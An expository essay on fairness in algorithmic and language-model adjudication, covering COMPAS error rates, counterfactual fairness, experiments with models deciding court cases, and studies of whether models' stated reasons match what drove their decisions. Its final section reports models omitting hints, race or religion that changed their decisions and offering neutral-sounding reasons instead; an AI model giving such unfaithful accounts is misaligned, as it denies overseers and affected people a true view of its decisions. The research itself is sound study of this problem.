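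Critics also dispute how much Hedden's coin example shows about people. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that his argument doesn't apply to most of today's automated decision systems, where the criteria he rejects may still matter. Hedden grants that race, unlike a room, affects people's behaviour and the traits a predictor uses, and that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* challenges calibration itself, arguing that in ordinary hiring nobody thinks a lack of calibration must amount to unfair bias.

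Whether a score is fair also depends on how it is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a higher false positive rate for black prisoners seems unfair if a flag leads to prison, but not if it leads to helpful services. Hedden's example is a good reason to reject the idea that a fair rule must meet every definition of fairness, but it doesn't establish that calibration, or any other single measure, is enough to make a rule fair.

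### If the records are wrong

Another reply is that the difference in base rates exists only in the recorded data. ProPublica counted arrests, and police may detect some groups' offences more often than others'. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to sell or use drugs, although black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. The limited evidence on violent crime suggests much less distortion in arrest data.

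Fogliato and colleagues asked whether the gaps in COMPAS's performance would disappear if black and white defendants really reoffended at the same rate. They assumed that the records were complete for black defendants but missed enough white reoffenders to explain the whole difference in base rates. For that to be true, about 12 percent of the white defendants, or 294 people by ProPublica's counts, must have reoffended without being arrested.

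If those 294 people had the same mix of scores as other white defendants with no new arrest, the white false positive rate would stay at 23 percent, and the false negative rate would rise from 48 to 54 percent. Even on the most extreme assumptions about their scores, the white false positive rate couldn't exceed 29 percent, and the false negative rate couldn't fall below 37 percent. The rates for black defendants are 45 and 28 percent, so neither gap would close.

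If the true base rates are equal, COMPAS's defenders can't use the theorems to excuse its unequal errors, because equal base rates are one of the two exceptions. If the recorded rates are roughly right, unequal errors are largely unavoidable, but someone still has to decide which inequality to accept.

ProPublica's data also had a processing error, unrelated to policing. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the error inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. The error affects the predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

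The theorems also take the base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that decisions leave people's behaviour unchanged. Green (2021) argues more broadly in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the impossibility comes from judging a decision procedure in isolation. A court that responded to high scores with reminders and bus fare instead of jail would still have unequal error rates, but a wrong rating would do far less harm.

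### Rulings with no outcome to check

The theorems' arithmetic can apply to a dispute over whether somebody broke a contract, even though the judge isn't predicting anything and the correct answer may already exist. Suppose groups A and B in the earlier table are two groups of tenants claiming their deposits, "reoffend" means "has a valid claim", and a flag is a win. Landlords who face an unfounded claim would then lose 15 percent of the time against tenants in group A and 3.75 percent against those in group B, even though a win would be equally likely to be correct in both groups.

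Different base rates wouldn't matter if an adjudicator made no mistakes, and this exception is also more realistic for deposit claims than for bail cases. Nobody can know for certain whether a defendant will reoffend, but a signed inventory and a bank statement may settle a deposit claim completely.

Nobody has a list of correct answers from which to calculate the error rates. When lawyers reasonably disagree about what a clause means, there may be no agreed answer. An auditor could instead check whether tenants from each group win equally often, a standard called statistical parity. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, notes that checking for equal error rates requires reliable correct answers, which aren't always available, and that many legal and professional frameworks use statistical parity. But equal win rates would be a poor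 target if one group brought stronger claims.

### The counterfactual definition

A more suitable standard for such rulings is that the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) states a version that goes back to Kusner and colleagues in 2017:

P(Ŷₐ = o | Z = z, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = o | Z = z, A = a)

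A is the protected attribute, a is the person's actual group, a′ is another group, and Z is the rest of what is known about the person. Ŷₐ′ is the decision the person would have received as a member of the other group, and o is a possible result, such as winning. For a language model, the paper approximates this with a counterfactual test that changes the demographic information in the prompt. The test requires similar behaviour on the task, but not identical text, since a pronoun may properly change.

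This definition doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so it works for disputed contracts. It also fits the idea of bias as something that causes a shift in decisions. But it doesn't measure whether the decisions are good, so an adjudicator that dismissed every claim would pass.

Counterfactual fairness depends heavily on what changes along with the person's group. COMPAS doesn't ask for race, so a test that changed only a defendant's recorded race would find no effect. A fuller test would also change everything that race influences, such as housing and past arrests, but that requires a causal account of those influences. Rho (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, estimated a range of possible effects for COMPAS because the available data are not enough to determine the exact size. Rho found that changing race to African-American was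 associated with higher scores, but classified this effect as spurious, meaning that it came from shared background causes rather than from race itself.

Changing a name has the opposite problem, because it changes more than the race suggested. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, warns that names also signal social class and familiarity, and that no test using only names can fully separate these signals. It therefore treats any gap as a response to everything a name suggests. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its 40 pairs of names, and adds that its results may not carry over to dialect, photographs or explicit statements of race.

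In a segregated city, a tester who changes race but keeps the postcode may create a combination that hardly exists. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a study of credit decisions, avoids this by comparing people from different groups who have similar finances. The study doesn't claim that these matched pairs show what changing a person's race would cause.

Some philosophers and legal scholars question whether sex or race can be isolated from a person's other traits. In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that some social differences between men and women are part of what sex is, not just effects of it. Society steers men towards mathematics, and on their view this is part of what being a man means socially. If so, changing an applicant's sex while keeping the maths degree doesn't isolate sex. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals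 in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) similarly doubt that there is a coherent way to change a person's race and nothing else.

*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes "backtracking" counterfactuals, which trace a difference back to earlier circumstances instead of changing race by itself. A simpler answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Weinberger, is to study the signals of race rather than race itself. A tester can change the surname in a file without settling what race is.

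For many disputes that is enough. If a tenant loses because her surname sounds foreign, poor or unfamiliar, the decision is biased, because none of these is relevant to the dispute over the carpet. The tester may not know whether the bias is racial, which matters for a discrimination claim, but can still tell that the adjudicator used something irrelevant.

Asylum cases are harder to test for bias. Changing an applicant's nationality from Colombian to Norwegian also changes the merits of the claim, because the judge has to assess the danger in the applicant's own country. Before running the test, someone has to decide which effects of nationality the law permits, and a mistake there could make a proper distinction look like bias or hide real bias.

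## Whether language models ignore what the law says is irrelevant

Researchers can avoid the problem with nationality in asylum cases by varying a detail that has no legal bearing. Spamann and Klöhn did this in the war crimes appeal, where federal judges favoured the remorseful general. Language models have since decided the same appeal and other cases in which researchers changed dozens of irrelevant facts. Some models ignored these facts, while others gave longer sentences when told that the judge had no savings.

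### GPT-4o and the war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same four versions of the appeal that the judges had read. The model decided each version 25 times at a temperature of 0.7.

The complete file was too long for GPT-4o, which could take in at most 128,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) at once. The trial judgments alone averaged about 229,000 tokens. The model therefore first summarised the trial judgment and the precedent, then decided the appeal from these summaries and the full text of the statement of facts, briefs and statute.

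The study's figures imply the following shares of affirmed convictions. Three judges apparently pressed the wrong button, so for them the shares use the decision that each judge's reasons support.

| Defendant | Precedent supports | GPT-4o | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Conviction | 100% | 40% |
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Acquittal | 80% | 83% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Conviction | 96% | 100% |
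| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Acquittal | 72% | 88% |

GPT-4o responded to the precedent, affirming the conviction 98 percent of the time when the precedent supported conviction and 76 percent when it supported acquittal. It did not favour the sympathetic defendant. It affirmed Horvat's conviction in 90 percent of runs and Vuković's in 84 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce. The model and the judges disagreed mainly when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported conviction. In that version, GPT-4o affirmed every time, 60 percentage points more often than the judges.

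With 50 runs for each defendant, the standard error of the difference between them is about 7 points. The experiment can therefore rule out a preference for the sympathetic general as large as the judges' (about 40 points), but not one of 5 points.

Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, but it only partly followed the precedent. It still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent supported acquittal. That wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the precedent wasn't binding. But Posner and Saran suspect that the model tends to affirm trial decisions, perhaps because it has learned that most appeals fail. If so, it has a bias towards whichever side won the trial, unrelated to sympathy.

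### Other prompts and other models

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. The effect of the precedent disappeared, but GPT-4o still didn't favour Horvat, and its opinions tended to mention his reconciliation work only to dismiss it. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, who accepts that morality and policy influence judges, it still affirmed Horvat's conviction every time and used moral and policy arguments to defend the existing rule.

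Only one of Posner and Saran's changes to the prompt made GPT-4o's decisions depend on whether the defendant was sympathetic. When they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar, it agreed with the conviction more often if the defendant was sympathetic. The p-value was 0.012, but they had tried several prompts, which made it more likely that one would produce such a result by chance. They say that this change made the model more like a human judge, but the human judges agreed with the conviction less often if the defendant was sympathetic. If the effect is real, describing the job differently was enough to make an irrelevant detail affect the model's decisions, so a court can't rely on a test that used a different prompt from its own.

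They also repeated the original experiment with six other models, each at two temperatures. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest, followed the precedent and showed no sympathy effect. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both temperatures, and GPT-4.1 did so only at the higher one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic defendant, but only at the lower temperature. These four models read the full file. The other two, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, worked from summaries and, like GPT-4o, showed no sympathy effect.

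Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries removed the subtle details that made Horvat sympathetic. But they also say that those details appeared only in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. The models may simply differ from one another. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because no model decided the appeal from both kinds of file.

### A car accident in Kansas

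A war crimes appeal is unlike most judges' daily work, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, turned to an ordinary accident claim that Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 federal judges. Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a car driven by her friend Gary Rodgers. A court has already valued her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000, and the judge only has to decide which state's law applies. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, while Kansas law, as the file describes it, caps the award at $250,000.

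The right answer depends partly on where the court sits. Wyoming judges follow a clear rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota judges follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both people lived at the time. Klerman and Spamann always placed the accident in one state and the shared home in the other, so the two courts should reach opposite answers. They also made either Parker or Rodgers more likeable, through details such as working as a paramedic rather than dealing drugs.

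These choices produce eight versions. GPT-5 read the complete file and decided each version 25 times. In all 200 runs, it gave the answer that Klerman and Spamann counted as correct. The judges, who had 50 minutes each, did so 52 percent of the time. Neither the model nor the judges significantly favoured the likeable party. The absence of mistakes in 200 runs suggests that the model's error rate is below about 1.5 percent, but only for these eight closely related files.

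Posner and Saran also checked whether GPT-5 had memorised the experiment. It could not identify the source of the materials, and several times it confidently misattributed them to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. It still followed the law in every run when the prompt revealed that this was an experiment.

Gemini 3 Pro was also correct every time. Older models did worse:

| Model | Decisions that followed the law |
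|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

None of the models showed a sympathy effect here. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where both people lived, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one. A court that measured only consistency would therefore have rated it as highly as GPT-5.

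The judges' score may be unfairly low, because it depends on reading South Dakota's standard as a fixed rule about shared homes. Posner and Saran point out that the standard lists several other connections, including the place of the injury. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there, which seems a reasonable way to apply the standard.

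Wyoming's rule leaves no such room. If the four versions for each court count equally, the judges followed the law about 77 percent of the time in Wyoming and 45 percent in South Dakota. GPT-5's lead over the judges under Wyoming's clear rule was therefore about 23 percentage points, rather than the 48 calculated from the headline figures.

### Is strict rule-following a defect?

When the judges departed from the law, they tended to avoid the cap on compensation. Nebraska law, which has no cap, was the correct choice for 54 percent of the judges, but 69 percent chose it. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges thought it unjust to cut a badly injured woman's compensation by two-thirds. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, and the Kansas court did so in 2019, after the judges took part in the experiment. The two Llama models also tended to avoid the cap, while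 GPT-5 applied it exactly when the file required it.

Legal realists argue that judges should sometimes depart from a rule that would produce a bad result, and that the public accepts the law partly because judges do this. On that view, GPT-5's perfect score is a reason for concern. Posner and Saran doubt that following the rules more strictly makes a better judge, but they don't settle the question.

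In their earlier paper, they also argued that anyone who calls GPT-4o a better judge than the professionals must say the same of law students, because it decided the war crimes appeal much as the students had. Posner repeated the point in his April lecture, the University of Chicago Law School reports, asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

This argument is weaker than it sounds. Law students lack a judge's experience with witnesses, lawyers and the consequences of past rulings, but the appeal depended on one point of law, and both sides had agreed on the facts. Students could well be better than judges at deciding such an appeal and still be unfit for the rest of the job, and the same may be true of a language model.

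The realist argument also fits the accident case better than the appeal. A judge who refuses to apply the cap can give a reason that covers every badly injured plaintiff. The judges in the appeal seem to have responded to one general's remorse, which has no bearing on what the crime requires. But the cap can also be defended, since without it the driver, Rodgers, would have to pay roughly half of the full award himself. A judge who avoids the cap out of concern for Parker is also deciding that Rodgers should pay that money, which he would not owe under the applicable law.

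Posner and Saran offer two explanations for the models' formalism. Models learn from opinions and textbooks that describe judges as following the law and rarely mention their other motives. Developers may also have trained the models to respect legal rules. A court that wanted more flexibility could write exceptions into its instructions, but GPT-4o's response to the realist prompt suggests that a model might not use them. Posner and Saran think AI could at most decide low-stakes disputes that only require applying rules mechanically, with human judges able to review the results.

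### Sixty-five facts that shouldn't matter

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test using Chinese criminal cases. They took 1,100 real judgments and chose 65 factors that should not affect sentencing. For each factor, they added a statement such as "Defendant is female" to the file and then changed it. The factors have 161 possible values in total, so the resulting dataset, JudiFair, contains 1,100 × 161 = 177,100 versions of the cases.

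The factors describe the defendant, the victim, the defence lawyer, the prosecutor, the judge or the procedure (such as whether the court broadcast the trial online). Hu and colleagues left out cases in which a factor could lawfully count. For example, they didn't vary a defendant's occupation in bribery cases, because the law treats officials differently.

Sixteen models decided the cases, 15 of them at a temperature of 0. The first measure, inconsistency, is how often the sentence changes when the irrelevant fact changes. It ranged from 7.5 percent of judgments for GLM 4 Flash to 59 percent for LFM 40B, with a median of about 17 percent. Such a change may be noise, because some models give different answers to an identical prompt even at a temperature of 0.

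The second measure, bias, is whether the changes tend to go in one direction. For each factor, Hu and colleagues compared versions of the same judgment using a regression. With only two versions, it has the form

ln(months + 1) = level for this judgment + α × (1 if the fact is changed, otherwise 0) + error

A coefficient α of 0.108 means that the change makes sentences about 11 percent longer, because e^0.108 is about 1.11. This would add about four months to a three-year sentence.

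Hu and colleagues made 96 comparisons for each model and counted those with a p-value below 0.1. An unbiased model should have produced about ten such results by chance. Phi 4 produced 39, and 14 of the 15 models produced significantly more than chance would explain.

These are some of the estimated effects on sentence length:

| Fact in the file | GLM 4 | GLM 4 Flash | Gemini Flash 1.5 | Qwen2.5 7B |
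|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant is a woman, not a man | −3% | +6% | +11% | +11% |
| Defendant is from an ethnic minority, not Han | +2% | −9% | −12% | −10% |
| Defendant has no savings, not a million yuan | −5% | −11% | −5% | no clear effect |
| Judge has no savings, not a million yuan | +7% | +6% | +12% | +6% |

Most of the significant effects were between 1 and 12 percent, though a few were larger. Their direction often depended on the model. Even GLM 4 and GLM 4 Flash, which belong to the same family, had opposite biases on both sex and ethnicity. Hu and colleagues write that the models' biases tend to mirror those of real courts, with women generally treated more leniently. Their detailed results support this less clearly than they suggest, because at least four models gave women longer sentences.

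The judge's savings had a surprisingly large effect given that no real case file would mention them, possibly because stating the fact outright makes it look important. JudiFair therefore measures how models react to irrelevant facts pointed out to them, and the effects might be smaller in an ordinary file.

The third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, tests whether the model's sentences are further from the real court's for one group than for another. Suppose the real sentence was 150 months. A model that gives men 100 months and women 200 is biased, but equally inaccurate for both. If it gave men 140 months and women 200, it would be much less accurate for women. Hu and colleagues found significant imbalances in 14 of the 15 models. This measure treats human sentences as the standard, although those may be biased too. The models were also inaccurate overall, with an average error of 65 months.

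More random models showed fewer significant biases, and raising the temperature from 0 to 1 had the same effect. Randomness doesn't make a model fairer, because it hides bias without removing it. Models whose sentences were closer to the courts' actual sentences also showed more bias. Hu and colleagues think that learning from real judgments may make models more accurate but less fair, though any bias is also easier to find in a less random model.

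Newer and larger models were no fairer than older and smaller ones. But the study mostly covered small and medium-sized models that don't reason before answering, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini Flash 1.5. It is good evidence that scaling up within that range didn't fix the unfairness, but it is weak evidence about models like GPT-5.

### Newer models in other roles

A small study suggests that GPT-5 may be less reliable when it has to choose an amount. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave five models an invented employment-discrimination case against either an ordinary company or a prestigious one. The reasoning version of GPT-5 awarded an average of $13.9 million against the ordinary company and $21.8 million against the prestigious one. Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded $24.3 million and $74.5 million.

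These averages come from only ten runs each, and Gemini's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. A single $325 million award adds $32.5 million to a ten-run average, so one run could explain much of Gemini's gap. Prestige might also suggest that a company is rich, which can be a lawful reason for higher punitive damages. The study is stronger evidence that awards vary widely than that the models are biased.

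*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 500 invented American criminal cases. Each model played 12 jurors with assigned backgrounds and political views, and decided each case with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. The statement left 68 to 86 percent of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 became harsher after 14 percent of statements and more lenient after 8 percent. GPT-5.5 moved in each direction after about 9 percent.

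The simulated jurors were generally harsher on defendants with backgrounds opposed to their own. The experiment shows that a prompt can introduce a kind of favouritism that GPT-4o didn't show when Posner and Saran asked it to consider sympathy. It doesn't show that the same models would be biased as judges, because Wu had told them to act as people with particular views. The statements could also contain relevant evidence, such as an account of self-defence.

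### When the model changes

A model can also treat one side worse without using any irrelevant fact. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test on 99 real disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, over failed transfers, unauthorised withdrawals and contested charges. Given the same instructions and decision rules, ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14.

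The testers then replaced Claude Opus 4.7 with the next version, Opus 4.8. Eleven outcomes changed, ten of them in the company's favour, which left customers with five wins. If each change had been equally likely to help either side, ten or more of the 11 would favour the same side in only about one test in 85.

The main reason seems to be a stricter reading of the burden of proof, the rule about which side must prove its case. One customer contested a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022. Lemon had no authentication evidence linking the customer to the payment. The older version treated this lack of evidence as a strong sign of fraud and ruled for the customer. The newer version also found Lemon's defence weak, but ruled that the customer hadn't proved the claim.

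Courts have to decide who carries the burden of proof, so this isn't bias in the sense of counting a factor that should be ignored. The newer version may even have applied the rules more correctly. But customers' chances fell because a developer updated its product, even though the rules stayed the same. A company that knows which version favours it could also name that version in its contracts. The article recommends panels of several models to reduce this risk. Its authors all work for or supervise Kleros, a dispute-resolution service that uses panels of human jurors, so they aren't neutral about panels.

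Legal advice varies even more between models. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 decisions about whether to break a contract after a better offer, when money can compensate the other party. In the basic version of the test, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. The models were advising a party rather than judging a dispute, so the difference may not carry over to rulings. But the results show that two models can each be highly consistent and still disagree about nearly every case.

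Carissa Chen, a graduate student in law and economics, also found that language models' legal interpretations are unstable. Harvard Law School reports that Chen put 100 questions about the meaning of legal texts to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. The same commercial product could give a different answer a few months later. Telling a model that red is the best colour in the world also influenced its answer to whether a tomato is a vegetable. Without a rate for such changes, it is unclear how often irrelevant text would change a ruling.

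Alana Frederick, who worked with Judge Newsom on his opinion about landscaping, argues that models' reliance on prediction is an advantage, because a model trained on experiments about how people understand language could predict the ordinary meaning of a legal term quite well. Chen accepts a narrower use. If many models agree on an answer whatever the prompt, as with whether a car is a vehicle, people probably agree on it too. That would help a court recognise easy questions, but courts mostly need help with hard ones.

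A court could avoid changes over time by keeping one version of a model. The sentences it imposed would probably vary less than judges' do. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence, and found significantly less variation among the models' sentences than among the judges'. But keeping the same version would also preserve whatever biases it has.

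### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the kind of answer the models had to give. If a ruling comes down to two words, and the first scores d more than the second, the formula for choosing the next word gives the first, at a temperature of 1, a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose an irrelevant fact lowers d by 0.5. In a clear case, where d starts at 6, the probability falls only from 99.75 to 99.59 percent, and the change would almost certainly not show up in 25 runs. In a close case, where d starts at 0, the probability falls from 50 to 38 percent. A sentence measured in months can show a small shift even when guilt is clear, because 36 months can become 40.

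GPT-5 may therefore be somewhat sensitive to the parties' characters despite its perfect record on the accident case, as long as that sensitivity was never strong enough to change the answer. A litigant with a clear case needs only the right answer, but this record offers much less protection to a litigant with a close one.

The amount of discretion matters too. Wyoming's rule has one correct answer, but a court choosing a prison term can usually defend a range of terms, and an irrelevant fact can move its choice within that range without producing an obvious legal error. Consistent with this, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick both followed Wyoming's rule more reliably than South Dakota's standard. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed both perfectly, but even the standard came with precedents that pointed to a single state.

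The studies also had very different chances of finding a bias. Posner and Saran varied how sympathetic a party was in two disputes, while Hu and colleagues varied 65 factors across 1,100 judgments. A model could ignore a general's remorse and still respond to a defendant's ethnicity. JudiFair was large enough to detect effects of 1 or 2 percent, which the war crimes experiment would almost certainly have missed.

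Finally, GPT-5 is much more capable than most of the models in JudiFair, and it decided an American civil case rather than Chinese criminal ones. The most useful next experiment would be to give JudiFair's files to GPT-5 or a newer model. The disagreement would more likely be due to discretion in sentencing if the judge's savings still affected the sentence, and to the weakness of the earlier models if they didn't.

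## Whether the written reasons show what drove the decision

Hu and colleagues needed 177,100 versions of their cases to discover that a judge's savings could lengthen a sentence, but a defendant has only one judgment to read. If models always named the factors that changed their decisions, the defendant could find a bias by reading the reasons. Researchers can test whether models do this, but most tests use exam questions, job applications and loans, so the results apply to court rulings only by analogy.

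### The basic test

A faithfulness test adds one step to a counterfactual test. If the decision flips when one detail changes, the tester reads the reasons for both decisions and checks whether they mention the detail. If they don't, the reasons may have left out what changed the result. But a single flip may be random variation, so the tester again needs many pairs.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 by planting misleading cues in prompts, such as example questions whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their written reasoning, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*.

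Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Testers give these models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A, and measure how often the models acknowledge the hint when it changed their answer. Young reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young then ran the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Their rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

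The result also depends on which text the tester reads. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though final answers may simply be shorter. Either way, a court's published opinion corresponds to the final answer, so a court that discards the chain of thought may be discarding the more revealing text. The exact percentages are uncertain, because three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

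Models can give unfaithful reasoning even when no one has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) describes models that answer yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" when asked separately, with a plausible argument each time. A court could run a similar check on an AI adjudicator by asking it whether the tenant's evidence is stronger than the landlord's and, separately, whether the landlord's is stronger than the tenant's.

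A surname is much less conspicuous than a hint, which is an explicit statement that a model can easily repeat. Tests that vary the details in ordinary applications come closer to showing what a court needs to know.

### Résumés and anti-bias instructions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview job candidates. They used real information technology résumés and changed only the cues to race and gender, such as the candidate's name. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

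In a simple version of the test, the instructions worked, and the models interviewed each group at nearly the same rate. Karvonen and Marks then made the prompt more realistic. They added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. With the same instructions, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points and always favoured black over white candidates and women over men. For Mistral Small 24B, adding details about Meta raised the racial gap from 2 points to 11. The gap persisted in three other models after the researchers removed the language about diversity from Meta's page, which might otherwise have explained the result.

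The pattern was hard to predict. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gaps, but adding the top-10-percent rule brought them back. A court that tested its instructions on short, tidy files could easily conclude they worked, then find they failed on real ones. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* also found that explicit fairness instructions weren't enough to stop models from favouring women in a Japanese setting.

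Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender in any condition with a significant gap. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, in a setting where it chose black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés flipped when the demographic cue changed. Its chain of thought never acknowledged the cue in any of these cases and gave neutral-sounding reasons instead. Chance may explain some of these flips, but not all, because the overall gap was statistically significant.

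Anyone reading those explanations would have thought that the anti-bias instruction had worked. The federal judges in the war crimes appeal similarly did not mention sympathy in their opinions. Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the models' activations than giving them instructions, but editing activations requires access to the model's internals.

Anti-bias instructions can also make the written reasons worse. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) audited several models by running real mortgage applications through them. The audit did not give the models an applicant's race, but the files contained proxies for it. Anti-bias prompts made the models more likely to give applicants from minority neighbourhoods the reason "Other", which is vague and hard to contest. Comparing only approval rates would have missed the bias in one model, Mistral, which showed almost no gap in its decisions but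 still gave those applicants different and more numerous reasons for denial.

### An automated search for hidden factors

Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to test race and gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot*, by Iván Arcuschin, David Chanin and colleagues, describes a way to search for factors that nobody has thought of. They applied it to seven models and three tasks: choosing whom to interview from 1,336 résumés, deciding on 2,500 invented loan applications, and deciding on 1,500 invented university applications.

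To begin the search, the researchers grouped similar files and gave 30 of them to OpenAI's o3 model, which listed factors that might influence a biased decision-maker. The model received the files but not the decisions, so it couldn't pick out factors that happened to fit them. After the researchers removed duplicates and badly constructed tests, 90 factors remained for hiring, 152 for loans and 79 for admissions.

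A second model then writes two versions of each file, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. The model under test decides both versions and writes out its reasoning. Another model checks whether the reasoning cites the factor. If the reasoning cites it in more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision flipped between versions, the researchers treat the factor as openly cited and drop it. They also drop factors that the model under test cites in more than 30 percent of its responses to the original files.

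McNemar's test determines whether each remaining factor has a real effect. Let b be the number of files approved only with the factor and c the number approved only without it. Files that get the same decision both times don't count. If the factor makes no difference, b and c should be about equal, and the statistic

(b − c)² / (b + c)

should be small. By chance alone it exceeds 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time. But 152 useless factors would produce seven or eight false alarms at that level, so Arcuschin and colleagues divided the 5 percent by the number of factors tested. A factor that passes this stricter test while the model rarely cites it is what they call an unverbalized bias.

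### One sentence about religion

One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other, and neither set of reasons mentioned religion. The applicant's debt-to-income ratio was described as an insurmountable problem in the rejection, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval.

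Over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 92 decisions (0.037 × 2,500). The paper reports a p-value of about one in a million. From that figure one can work out that roughly 350 decisions flipped, about 221 in favour of the minority religion and 129 against it:

(221 − 129)² / (221 + 129) ≈ 24.2

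The reasoning cited religion in 12.4 percent of the flipped cases, or about 43 of the 350.

Many of these flips were probably noise. Each version ran only once, at a temperature of 0.7, and 129 flips went against the overall trend. If chance favours neither direction, religion must account for at least 92 of the flips. Even if all 43 citations of religion came from those 92 cases, the written reasons would have omitted it in more than half of them.

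The same arithmetic reveals a weakness in the 30 percent threshold. A model that cited religion in exactly the 92 cases where it mattered, and in no others, would have a citation rate of 26 percent. The procedure would still classify religion as an unverbalized bias. The threshold is therefore only a rough guide when an effect is small and the decisions are noisy. But most of the citation rates that the paper gives for its examples are so low that this hardly matters:

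| Factor that helped the applicant | Model and task | Rise in approvals, in percentage points | Flipped cases that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Formal writing | Gemma 3 27B, loans | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Being a woman | Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Fluent Spanish | QwQ-32B, hiring | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 3.7 | 12.4% |
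| Flawless English | Gemma 3 12B, loans | 3.5 | 1.0% |

One of the ethnicity cases shows how hard such a bias is to spot. A 55-year-old janitor applying for a loan reports an annual income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it, citing a suspiciously high income for a janitor and possible fraud. When the application described him as African American, the model approved it, citing the same figure as a strong income. An appeal court that read only the rejection would probably find nothing wrong with it, because the income is odd for a janitor.

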